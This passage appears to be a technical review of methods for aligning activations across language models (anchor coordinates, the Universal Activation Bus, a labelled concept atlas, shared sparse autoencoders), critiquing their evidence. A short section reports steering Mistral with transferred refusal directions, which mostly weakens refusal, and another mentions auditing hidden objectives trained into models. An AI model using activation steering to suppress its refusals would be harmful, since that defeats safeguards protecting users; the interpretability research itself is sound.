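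The ten-way test has a similar problem. Eight of the ten behaviours each take their positive examples from a separate benchmark, while gender and racial bias share one. The probe also confuses these two more than any other pair. On Mistral, it recognised all the gender-bias prompts but only 1% of the racial-bias ones. Kim and Han conclude that the two biases occupy one region of the space, but a probe that had learned to recognise benchmarks would give the same result.

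The claim that the unseen model needs no labelled examples is also not strictly true. Kim and Han chose each model's layer by how well its behavioural directions agreed with those of the other models, and finding those directions takes labelled prompts. For reading, this hardly matters, because simply using the layer five eighths of the way through each model gave slightly better results.

### Steering Mistral

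To test steering, Kim and Han added the rebuilt vector to Mistral's activations at strengths from −5 to +5. They compared it with a direction extracted from Mistral itself and with one random vector. The table shows the change in each score between strengths −5 and +5.

| Score | Rebuilt from anchors | Mistral's own | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
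| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The rebuilt direction clearly contains some information about these behaviours, since it has 71 to 98% of the effect of Mistral's own direction on refusal and a little under half on sentiment and emotion. However, the refusal score is the share of answers that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels as safe, so a harmless but incoherent answer counts as a refusal. Most of the change on WildJailbreak also comes from weakening refusal. The score falls from 0.81 without steering to 0.64 at −5, but rises only to 0.86 at +5.

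Steering failed for bias and mathematics. Neither bias score moved steadily in one direction, even with Mistral's own vectors. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 64% to 4% or less at both extremes of steering strength, and a random vector also cut it to about 15%. The mathematics probe is nearly perfect, so a probe can detect a concept accurately even when steering fails to control it.

### Choosing the anchors

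With Mistral as the unseen model, cutting the anchors from 300 to 75 lowered ten-way accuracy only from 83.8% to 83.2%. The small drop is encouraging, but sorting prompts into ten broad groups takes few coordinates. When Moschella's group tried a finer task, classifying images into 20 categories, accuracy kept rising as they added anchors.

The choice of anchors mattered less than one might expect. For the word vectors, random anchors did about as well as anchors chosen to be far apart or near the centres of clusters, but restricting the choice to about a thousand very common words lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.84 in one direction. The anchors also do not have to resemble the texts under study. A classifier trained on English product reviews scored 79 on Spanish ones when the anchors were Wikipedia sentences, and 83 when they were translated reviews. With several models, anchors may be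 well spread in one model and bunched together in another. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) deals with this by selecting anchors in each model separately, pooling them and drawing a random subset.

The number of anchors limits what the coordinates can capture, however the anchors are selected. Suppose the anchors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Two texts with activations (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) then have identical coordinates, because both anchors are zero in the third component and its sign has no effect. After centring, 300 anchors span at most 299 directions, while Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions. A rebuilt vector lies within the anchors' span, and adding source models cannot extend that span.

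This could be one reason the rebuilt sentiment vector is weaker than Mistral's own. Two other possible reasons are the bias towards the anchors' main directions and real differences between the models. Sending Mistral's own direction through its own anchors and back, then steering with the result, would separate the first two effects from the differences between models. Kim and Han do not report this control.

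### Unequal spread of activations

Cosine coordinates work poorly when all activations point in roughly the same direction. In one English encoder that Maiorca's group used, different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, so the 0.97 they report for sentences translated into that encoder from other languages is less impressive than it looks.

In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) matched sentences between GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B. Random anchors with cosine similarity performed poorly, with R@1 between 0.3% and 10%. Their method reached 82% to 96%.

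It makes two changes. Each anchor becomes a weighted average of many inputs, with the same learned weights in every model, which evens out noise and keeps the anchors from duplicating one another. In place of the cosine, they use the whitened inner product

(x − μ)Σ⁻¹(a − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the model's average activation and Σ here is the covariance matrix of its activations. If an invertible matrix B transforms all the activations, Σ becomes BᵀΣB, and the product becomes (x − μ)B(BᵀΣB)⁻¹Bᵀ(a − μ)ᵀ. Every B cancels, so stretches no longer matter. In practice the group adds a correction to stabilise Σ⁻¹, which makes the cancellation approximate.

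The baseline follows the original method, which does not explicitly subtract the average activation. This omission may explain some of the baseline's failure, and Kim and Han do subtract it. A baseline with centred cosines would show how much of the gain requires whitening or learned anchors. The group did test whitening and learned anchors separately on images. With random anchors, the whitened product often gave worse classification than the cosine. The large gains in accuracy needed both changes.

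### Disagreement inside an average

For factual questions, Gemma's direction has a cosine similarity of −0.11 to −0.14 with the other models' directions. Kim and Han say that averaging cancels out such misaligned directions when there are three or more sources. They base this on ten-way accuracy for Mistral, which was 47% with Gemma as the only source and 81 to 86% with Gemma and two others. But that test uses a probe trained on the source models' pooled texts and doesn't use the averaged direction.

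The published cosines imply that, if Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma contribute vectors of equal length, the canonical direction for factual questions has a similarity of 0.85 to 0.90 with the first three and 0.22 with Gemma. It is somewhat similar to every model's direction, even though Gemma's disagrees with each of the others. The average has a length of 0.71, where full agreement would give 1, but step 4 rescales it and removes this sign of disagreement. Anyone using a canonical direction as evidence that models share a concept should therefore also report the similarities between individual models, as Kim and Han do in their appendix.

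### How much matched data anchors save

Anchors are themselves matched inputs, so the method can reduce the number of matched inputs needed but not eliminate them. The reduction appears large. Kim and Han need 75 to 300 prompts, whereas Zhou and colleagues fitted each rotation on about 4,000 sentence pairs. Gorbett and Jana used about 1.55 million token pairs from 4,000 questions for their affine maps at different depths. Kim and colleagues fitted their ridge maps on 40,000 matched positions.

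Those maps, however, have to preserve much finer distinctions than those between ten broad behaviours. In the screening by Kim and colleagues, a ridge map from Mistral-7B to a smaller Llama model found the right text only 2.6% of the time. In anchor coordinates, Mistral's behavioural directions have an average similarity of 0.74 with Llama's. The two studies use different Llama models and layers, but broad directions can evidently match across models even without a linear map that identifies individual texts. Anchors also need more data when they have to support finer work. Svendsen's group found that image classification performance levelled off at 5 to 15 matched inputs per dimension, which would mean roughly 20,000 to 60,000 inputs for a model as wide as Mistral.

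Rotations can also work with little data. Gabriel and colleagues fitted GPA on 128 texts after reducing the dimensions. Rotations can transfer directions between models too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation to vectors for concepts that two models share, then uses it to steer one model with the other's vectors for concepts left out of the fit. A fair comparison would fit a rotation on Kim and Han's 300 anchors and use it to transfer the same ten directions. Anchors do have the practical advantage that nobody needs access to two models at once. Someone with the new model needs only the list of prompts and the canonical direction.

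## Connecting each model to a fixed space with trained adapters

A vector rebuilt from anchors can only contain directions that the anchors span. Given enough matched text, a trained map avoids this limit and can connect a new model to an existing space. The space stays frozen, so probes and labels built in it remain valid, and researchers only have to fit the new model's map.

### Searching and steering with a labelled atlas

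The fixed space can be one that people can already interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 automatically labelled latents, as a "Concept Atlas" for other models. This avoids training and labelling a separate SAE for each one.

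To fit the map, they run 500,000 sentences through both models and record the highest value that each latent and each coordinate of the new model reaches in each sentence. From these values they compute a matrix T, whose row k describes coordinate k of the new model, often a single neuron, in terms of the latents. They compare five ways of computing T.

| Method | How T relates a coordinate to the latents | Search score | Steering score |
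|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Covariance of their activations | 0.16 | 36 |
| Correlation | Covariance divided by both standard deviations | 0.25 | 48 |
| Linear regression | Weights that best predict the coordinate from all latents | 0.03 | 7 |
| Semantic Lens | Average latent values on the sentences that activate the coordinate most | 0.80 | 23 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Best fit whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles | 0.97 | 85 |
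| Random | | 0.015 | 2 |

To find a concept in the new model, a researcher writes a query vector with 1 for each relevant latent and 0 elsewhere, then computes its cosine similarity with every row of T. The similarities rank the model's neurons and together form a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to an activation, then rescaling the result to the activation's original length, pushes the output towards the concept.

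For the search test, Puri and colleagues used 454 neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that already had descriptions. A language model wrote 20 texts to fit each description, and the average atlas values for these texts formed the query. The search score is the average of one divided by the right neuron's rank. They scored an impressive 0.97, but the test was favourable. They kept only neurons with reliable descriptions whose texts also activated them strongly, and the random score of 0.015 is what one would expect from ranking only those 454 neurons, not all 14,336 in the layer. A broader test measured how well a translated latent picks out the sentences that activate the original. For 100 random latents and eight models, Procrustes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86.

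Regression's search score oddly fell from 0.85 with 10,000 sentences to 0.03 with 500,000. This may be because the published formula has no ridge penalty, so the table is weak evidence against regression in general.

The steering score covers ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, with steering applied to five Llama layers at once. It measures how much the best steering strength increases the share of on-topic texts, relative to the largest possible increase. On single layers, steering vectors computed in Llama itself from labelled texts scored 37.8 on average, and vectors translated from the atlas scored 32.2, so most of the effect remains after translation. But the score doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. Under the instructions for the language model that judged the outputs, "Paris, Texas, USA" followed by a list of years gets full marks on the topic "Paris".

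An atlas can only represent concepts for which it has latents. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) builds an atlas from several models and attaches a new one by fitting only a decoder from the atlas to the new model's activations. To account for concepts the atlas lacks, it separately analyses whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct. The researchers trained three hidden objectives into both a Mistral and a Qwen model, and in all six cases the top-ranked latent in this remainder corresponded to the hidden objective.

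### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues learn a new space from several models instead of borrowing one model's latents. Their Universal Activation Bus has 3,072 unlabelled dimensions. Its four source models are Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, all read halfway up the network. An activation h from model m travels to model n in four steps:

1. Subtract model m's average, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and whiten the result. Whitening adds 1% of the average variance to every direction first, so that it doesn't blow up directions that hardly vary. Call the outcome Nₘ(h).
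2. Multiply by a matrix Aₘ, model m's encoder adapter, to get 3,072 numbers.
3. Pass these through a small neural network, Φ_in, which all models share. The output is the shared vector z = Φ_in(Nₘ(h)Aₘ).
4. Apply a second shared network, Φ_out, then model n's decoder adapter Bₙ, and undo model n's normalization. This gives the translation Nₙ⁻¹(Φ_out(z)Bₙ).

No part of this belongs to a particular pair of models, so four adapter pairs provide all twelve translations. The models themselves stay unchanged. Training uses about 1.4 million matched positions from web text, instructions, code and mathematics, and minimises

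L_self + L_cross + 0.1 · L_contrast.

The self-reconstruction loss, L_self, is the squared error after mapping a model's activation into the shared space and back. Using this loss alone would let each model use a separate region of the space. The cross-reconstruction loss, L_cross, is the squared error between an activation mapped through the space into another model and that model's own activation for the same text. Both losses use normalized activations.

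The contrastive loss works on batches of 4,096 matched positions. For text i and two models m and n, it is

−log [exp(cos(zₘᵢ, zₙᵢ)/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zₘᵢ, zₙⱼ)/0.07)],

where j runs over the batch. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right partner for text i. If the right partner has a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.5, the probability is 99.7% and the loss is close to zero. If the alternative has 0.85, the probability is 67%. Most of the pressure therefore comes from texts that look alike. This loss also rewards almost exactly what R@1 measures, so high retrieval accuracy on similar text is partly a sign that the training worked.

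### Joining the frozen space

After this training, Kim's group freeze the shared networks and all existing adapters. For a new model u, they estimate the normalization and then train only its two adapters, on 100,000 matched positions without labels. The loss is

L_self + ‖zᵤ − c‖²,

where c is the average of the source models' shared vectors for the same text. This average does the same job as the consensus table when a new model joins a GPA space with one rotation.

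Translation between the new model and the old ones works even though no term in the loss trains it. This is because the old decoders have learned to decode vectors close to c, and the new encoder learns to produce such vectors. The new decoder learns from vectors in the same region. Translation through an intermediate model can still lose information because the encoder and decoder are lossy.

The researchers tested this by leaving out each of five models in turn and adding it later. The fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, was their main test case. Among 3,600 positions from unseen documents of the same kinds as the training text, R@1 was at least 99.6% in every direction. For OLMo, 10,000 matched positions were enough to reach that level.

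On 3,600 new texts for nine behaviours, R@1 ranged from 61 to 79%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the many similar texts within each behaviour. That seems plausible, since the right text was among the ten nearest in 80 to 91% of cases, but the unfamiliar material may also have contributed.

The bus adds little to retrieval on familiar text, which was already near-perfect without it. The ridge maps to Llama that the researchers had used to screen the models reached 98.6 to 99.6% among 4,096 candidates. The bus does give all the models one stable space. Retrieval on the behavioural texts has more room for improvement, but the paper gives no ridge-map results for them.

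### The cost of a narrow space

Mapping the source models' activations into the space and back preserves them almost fully, with an FVE of 0.98 to 0.99. OLMo reaches only 0.73, or 0.77 if it is included in the original training. Kim's group point to OLMo's width of 4,096, which exceeds the space's 3,072 dimensions, as a cause, but hesitate to call it the only one.

Arithmetic supports their explanation. Whitening gives every direction about the same variance, and a decoder that starts from 3,072 numbers can reproduce at most 3,072 directions. The highest possible FVE for a model of width d is therefore about 3,072/d.

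| Model | Width | Approximate limit | Measured FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The limit is approximate because the 1% adjustment leaves weak directions with somewhat less variance than strong ones, which is how OLMo can reach 0.77. A wider space should preserve most of the information that is now lost. Losing it hardly affects prediction, since OLMo's next-token loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) rises by only 0.043 after the round trip. It matters more to a researcher looking for a rare feature, which may lie in one of the discarded directions.

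### Probes and latents in the shared space

For each behaviour, Kim and colleagues trained one probe on shared vectors from all four source models. These probes performed about as well as probes trained separately on each model's own activations, with an average AUROC of 0.966 compared with 0.963. They scored 0.959 when applied unchanged to OLMo.

For several behaviours, the two sides come from different datasets, so a probe could separate them by the datasets' style, as in Kim and Han's anchor study. Sentiment and emotion don't have this problem. On OLMo, the shared probes scored 0.968 for sentiment and 0.863 for emotion, which matched or beat most separate probes on the source models. The clearest drop was for bias, from at least 0.956 on the source models to 0.853 on OLMo.

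The space also separates different behaviours. Directions for the same behaviour in two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.815, while directions for different behaviours averaged −0.014.

The researchers then trained a single SAE on the shared vectors, with 32 active latents per text position. Two models processing the same text share about 24 of the 32, and this holds even for OLMo, although the SAE wasn't trained on its activations. The overlap mostly confirms the alignment, since one SAE applied to nearly identical vectors has to give similar results. Replacing an activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, more than the 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model's own activations.

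### Borrowing an interpreter from another model

Some tools exist for only one model, but the bus can make them usable with other models by translating those models' activations into that model's space. Kim and colleagues tried this with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model, receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

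The borrowed interpreter was made for Qwen2.5-7B, so the researchers connected Qwen2.5 to the bus, translated the other models' activations into its activation space and collected the interpreter's descriptions of them. They then trained a simple text classifier to recognise the nine behaviours from descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations. The classifier was correct on 95.3% of the descriptions for Qwen2.5, 88.2 to 94.4% for the source models and 84.9% for OLMo.

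OLMo's errors were mostly in sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of the texts. The shared probe detects sentiment well for OLMo, so the information reaches the shared space and is lost either on the way out of it or in the description. Yet OLMo scored highest on the similarity between the reconstructor's output and Qwen2.5's activation for the same text, so an overall similarity score can hide the loss of a whole concept.

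The published examples suggest that the descriptions capture the kind of text better than its details. For one medical passage, all four models' descriptions mention health or medical writing with expert commentary, but one gives the subject as a cancer prevention trial, another as ageing and cancer, a third as prostate imaging and the last as a debate about diet. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that natural-language descriptions of activations can be incomplete or factually wrong, and translation adds another source of error.

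### Continuing in another model's upper layers

Reading a translated activation is easier than computing with it. To test whether model B could compute with one, Kim's group ran model A on a text up to its middle layer, translated the activation at the last token, and inserted it at the same place in model B. Model B's upper layers then predicted the next token. The group did this for 1,000 texts in each direction.

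The combined model made the same prediction as model B in 72 to 88% of cases, while models A and B alone agreed in 59 to 67%. Agreement with A changed by only −1.5 to +3 percentage points. When prompted to identify itself, a combination of Llama's lower half and Qwen's upper half output that it was Qwen. The translated activation seems to carry the text's content, while B's upper layers determine how the text continues.

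But B has processed the whole text itself, and its upper layers can still use its own activations for every earlier token, so some of the agreement with B would remain even if the translation carried little information. The effect on next-token loss suggests that the translation does carry information. Translated activations raised the loss by at most 0.07 in the four source models and by 0.27 to 0.38 in OLMo, while replacing the activation with zeros in a separate test raised it by 4.5 to 8.7. However, zeros are nothing like a normal activation. A translated activation from a different text would be a fairer control, but the paper doesn't include one.

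Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, set a harder test by translating the activations at every token, so the second model has none of its own earlier activations to use. They connected Pythia, a transformer, with RWKV, a recurrent model, using a trained adapter whose shared space is as wide as the models' activations. The two models have the same tokenizer, width and number of layers, which makes the task easier. With the first five layers from Pythia and the other 27 from RWKV, accuracy on science questions was not significantly different from RWKV's. However, no combination matched Pythia, and prediction of Wikipedia text became much worse. The adapter was trained only on instruction data, so more varied data might help.

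Translated activations can closely match a model's own activations and still not improve its answers. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated activations from a small Pythia model to a larger one with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Adding the translated activations to the larger model's own did not help it answer multi-step questions, and using them as replacements made its answers worse. Such a similarity can be inflated by a component that is the same for every token. In Kotama and colleagues' space, this component makes up 65% of the vectors' squared length, and removing it lowers the correlation between the models from 0.965 to 0.901.

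### Models that failed the screening

All the bus results come from models that passed the screening against Llama-3.2-3B. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at an R@1 of 50% and rejected five of the nine candidates.

| Candidate | R@1 | FVE, Llama to candidate | FVE, candidate to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
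| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.30 | −1.33 |

The paper claims an interface only for "compatible" models, but the word "universal" in the name overstates the evidence. Only five of the ten model families, counting Llama, could be connected. The researchers later connected ten more models of various sizes, but these belong to the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, so they provide little evidence about new families. A probe that works on every model in the bus has been shown to work only on models whose activations resemble Llama's in this linear sense. A model's failure to connect isn't evidence against a finding either, because the probe can't be run on that model.

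Kim's group do not explain the failures, but the tokenizer may be one cause. Gorbett and Jana found that Gemma's tokenizer splits text so differently from those of other families that fewer than 23% of tokens match, and they blame this for Gemma's poor results in their own experiments. Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Yi also use SentencePiece-type tokenizers, while Llama and the four accepted models use byte-level tokenizers in the style of GPT-2. Apertus does not fit this pattern, because its tokenizer is also byte-level.

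The cause could also simply be mismatched rows, with the paired activations taken from slightly different points in the text. A ridge map fitted to such pairs would retrieve very little, and the published check that token boundaries line up covers only models that joined the bus.

Apertus seems to fail for a different reason. Llama's activations explain 30% of the variance in Apertus's, almost as much as in OLMo's. But predicting Llama's activations from Apertus's, the direction that determines R@1, gives an error more than twice the total variance. An unstable fit, perhaps caused by a few extreme activations, would explain this better than a lack of shared information.

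Other methods have connected models from the rejected families. Puri and colleagues built their atlas from a Gemma model, and one of its best matches was Ministral-8B, which comes from the same company as Mistral-7B. Their method compares whole sentences, so tokens don't have to line up. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains adapters from several models to one shared interpreter, and its descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's activations were competitive.

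Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma-3-1B to a frozen dictionary of latents built from three other models. With a trained encoder and decoder, it reached 98.4% of the FVE of an SAE made for Gemma alone. A linear alignment in the style of the atlas reached 69.2% for Gemma and 67.0% for a Qwen model, so Gemma was not unusually hard to align. These studies don't contradict the screening, because they use other versions of Gemma and other layers. But they suggest that the screening's result depends on the method, the layer and the use of single tokens, and that the rejected models might have joined the bus with trained adapters.

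It is also unclear whether the rejected models are isolated or just different from Llama. Using Qwen as the reference gave the same split, but Qwen belongs to the group that fits Llama. Gorbett and Jana list Mistral-Nemo and Apertus among their most compatible pairs, though that result is for the last layer. Repeating the screening with Mistral-7B or Apertus as the reference would show whether there is a second group of models with its own shared space.

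## One dictionary of features for several models

The Universal Activation Bus gives its models a common space, but the axes of that space have no labels, so Kim and colleagues had to train a sparse autoencoder on the shared vectors to break them into interpretable parts. Researchers can also build the shared space out of such parts from the start. Each axis is then a latent that ideally has the same meaning in every model, so that one label applies to all of them.

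### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE for a single model has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation x, the encoder computes one number for each latent,

a = ReLU((x − b)E + c),

where E, b and c are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The common TopK design keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as zD + b. Each row of D is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus the constant b. Training adjusts all the weights to bring the reconstruction close to x.

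The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has numbers. For SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues used 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, for activations of 1,152 or 2,048 numbers. Dictionaries are made this large because of the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, and the limit of k active latents builds the same assumption into the SAE.

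### Matching dictionaries after training

The obvious way to compare two models is to train an SAE for each and pair up the latents that are active on the same texts. Ognev's group tried this with four language models, matching each latent in one model's SAE to the most correlated latent in another's. They let several latents share a match, but even so, the median correlation was only 0.45.

Part of this mismatch comes from how SAEs are trained rather than from differences between the models. When they matched two SAEs of the same Qwen3 model, trained from different random starts, the median was 0.77. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few latents, and many dictionaries do about equally well at that. One SAE might have a single latent for the names of months, while another has one for each month. If all months are equally common, each month's latent correlates with the general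 one at only about 0.29, although both dictionaries cover the same words. A latent without a good partner is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

### Which models select and which reconstruct

Joint training avoids the matching step by using the same latent numbering for all models. Each model still has its own decoder, so latent 500 can have a different direction in each. Training has to ensure that latent 500 is active on the same texts in every model. The designs differ mainly in how they select the active latents and what each decoder receives.

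| Design | Selection of active latents in training | Input to each model's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All models together | One code common to all models |
| Universal SAE | One model, drawn at random | The code of that one model |
| SPARC | All models together | Its own model's code and, separately, each other model's |
| SharedSAE | All models together half the time, otherwise one at random | As in SPARC, with the other models' codes rescaled |

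Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Its encoder combines the activations of all the models into a single code, so each latent has the same strength in every model. Computing this code requires running all the models.

The Universal SAE removes that requirement. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. In each training step, one model's encoder produces the code, and all three decoders reconstruct their own model's activations from it. After training, more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired about equally often in all three models. Since a latent could fire equally often for cats in one model and cars in another, they also counted how often each latent fired in all three models on the same image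 patch. This happened in 27 to 34% of firings, depending on the model, and in more than half for the hundred or so most important latents.

Thasarathan and colleagues find a correlation of 0.63 between a latent's importance and its number of joint firings, and conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Some of that correlation is built into the measures, because they compute importance from a latent's average activation, and both this average and the number of joint firings rise with how often the latent fires. They also find that only 23 to 38% of the universal latents have a close counterpart in an ordinary SAE of the same model, and suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs of one model also differ in the latents they learn, so the comparison needs a second ordinary SAE as a baseline.

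*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds a stricter rule. It sums the encoder outputs of all the models and uses the total to select which k latents are active. Every model has to use these latents, but their strengths can differ between models. A cross-reconstruction loss also trains each model's code to reproduce the other models' activations.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE adapts this design to language models, with changes that allow each model to work alone after training:

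1. Match the texts across tokenizers with Jiralerspong and Bricken's windows, which give one activation per model for each window.
2. Run each model's encoder to get its code aₘ, with one number per latent.
3. Divide each code by its length and add the results. The k latents with the highest totals are the active ones for every model.
4. In a random half of the training steps, skip this vote and use the k largest entries of one randomly drawn model's code instead.
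5. Set all other entries to zero. Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's code, and again from every other model's code, rescaled to the length of its own model's.

The loss adds the average error of the self-reconstructions to that of the cross-reconstructions, plus a small term that revives unused latents.

Ognev and colleagues removed one component at a time in smaller training runs. Because typical activation lengths differ between the models by three orders of magnitude, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote without the division in step 3. Without step 4, Gemma's reconstruction score when it alone selected the latents was 0.155 instead of 0.727. Without the cross-reconstruction loss, one model's code explained only 4% of the variance in another model's activations, down from 60%, but the median correlation between the models' latents fell only from 0.87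 to 0.70. Latents can therefore be active together in several models even when a decoder can reconstruct very little of one model's activations from another model's code.

### Four small language models

The main experiment used activations from Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, taken at about 85% of each model's depth on English educational web text. In the table, FVE is the average over the four models when each model's latents are selected using that model alone. The correlations are between the strengths of the same latent in two models, and the table gives the median over latents.

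| Method | FVE | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, each model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | – | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The shared dictionary keeps 96.6% of the FVE of four separate dictionaries, and its correlations are 1.8 times as high as those from matching. The correlations remain high on text outside the dictionary's training data, with a median of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles.

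Ognev's group also replaced each model's activations with their reconstructions and let the model predict the next token. On a scale where 0 means as much damage as replacing every activation with the average and 1 means no damage, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963. A stricter measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole set of predicted probabilities moves. It rose from 0.274 with separate SAEs to 0.330 with SharedSAE, and for Qwen3 it rose from 0.186 to 0.309. Sharing therefore distorts some models' predictions noticeably more than others'.

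A shared code can also translate between models. In an early version of SharedSAE, one model's code reconstructed another model's activations with an average FVE of 0.726, while ridge maps between the raw activations reached 0.610. This comparison favors SharedSAE because step 5 rescales using the length of the target model's code at each token, which the ridge maps do not receive. In the smaller runs, using one fixed scale per model instead lowered the FVE from 0.602 to 0.545, and a drop of that size here would close about half of the gap between SharedSAE and the ridge maps.

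Gemma could be added to a frozen dictionary by training an encoder and decoder to use the latents that the original models select. The other three models did about as well when each was left out in turn and attached later, reaching 97 to 98% of the FVE of their separate SAEs. Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four layers use a different kind of attention, reached 97%, but only 43% without single-model selection during training. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B matched its separate SAE.

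For six labelled latents, activation strengths in the attached models correlated with those in the original models at 0.64 to 0.99. This is some evidence that the old labels still apply, although training pushes the new encoder towards such agreement. Good reconstruction alone would not prove that the labels apply, because the new decoder can learn any direction for a latent.

### Agreement created by joint selection

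SPARC and SharedSAE rank in opposite orders in the last two columns of the table. A made-up example with one latent and two models shows why joint selection can raise the correlation. Suppose the latent is among the k active ones when its combined response across both models is above 3 or, if selection is done separately for each model, when its response in that model is above 1.5.

| Text | Raw response in A, B | After joint selection | After separate selection |
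|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The latent's responses in the two models are unrelated, but joint selection turns it on in model B exactly where model A responds strongly and turns it off elsewhere. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the latent being on in both models or off in both.

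In an ablation, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINO and on the image and text parts of CLIP. They collected the 50 images that most activate a latent in each model and scored how closely the images' labels match between models. The score is 1 if the labels have the same frequencies and 0 if no labels are shared.

| Selection | Cross-reconstruction loss | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
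| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |

The last row describes three unconnected SAEs, so 0.17 is roughly the score expected by chance. Joint selection alone raises the score to 0.73, even though training then doesn't reward one model's code for describing another model's activations. Some of this agreement may be real, because joint selection also shapes the encoders during training. But the test uses joint selection too, so the score can't separate agreement the encoders learned from agreement produced by the selection itself. A Universal SAE scored 0.22, but it selects features separately for each model, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.80 overstates how much better SPARC's encoders agree.

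SPARC's median correlation dropped from 0.94 to 0.00 when Ognev and colleagues let each language model select latents alone instead of jointly. Joint selection had used only about 7,600 of SPARC's 32,768 latents on the test texts. A latent that joint selection never picks contributes to no reconstruction, so training does little to align it across the models. Selecting alone, Gemma used only about 7,700 latents, but Llama and OLMo each used more than 30,000. The median correlation was still 0.74 to 0.77 for the three pairs that include Gemma. It was zero for the other three because most of the latents scored for those pairs were rare ones outside the common core.

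SPARC therefore learns a shared core, and its median of zero understates this. At a single token, its four models select an average of 49 of 128 latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. The comparison is also uneven. SPARC's correlations come from 8 passes through the training data, while SharedSAE trained until it stopped improving, and only SharedSAE was trained with each model selecting latents on its own.

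Ognev's group also compared equal numbers of each method's most-used latents, which avoids the problem of rare ones. Of the 50 positions where a latent is most active in one model, 33 were shared with a second model for SharedSAE, 28 for the Universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for matched separate SAEs. SharedSAE still leads, but by a smaller margin than in the medians. Anyone using a shared dictionary to interpret a single model needs the figures for separate selection, because the other models will not be running.

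### The same label with partly different effects

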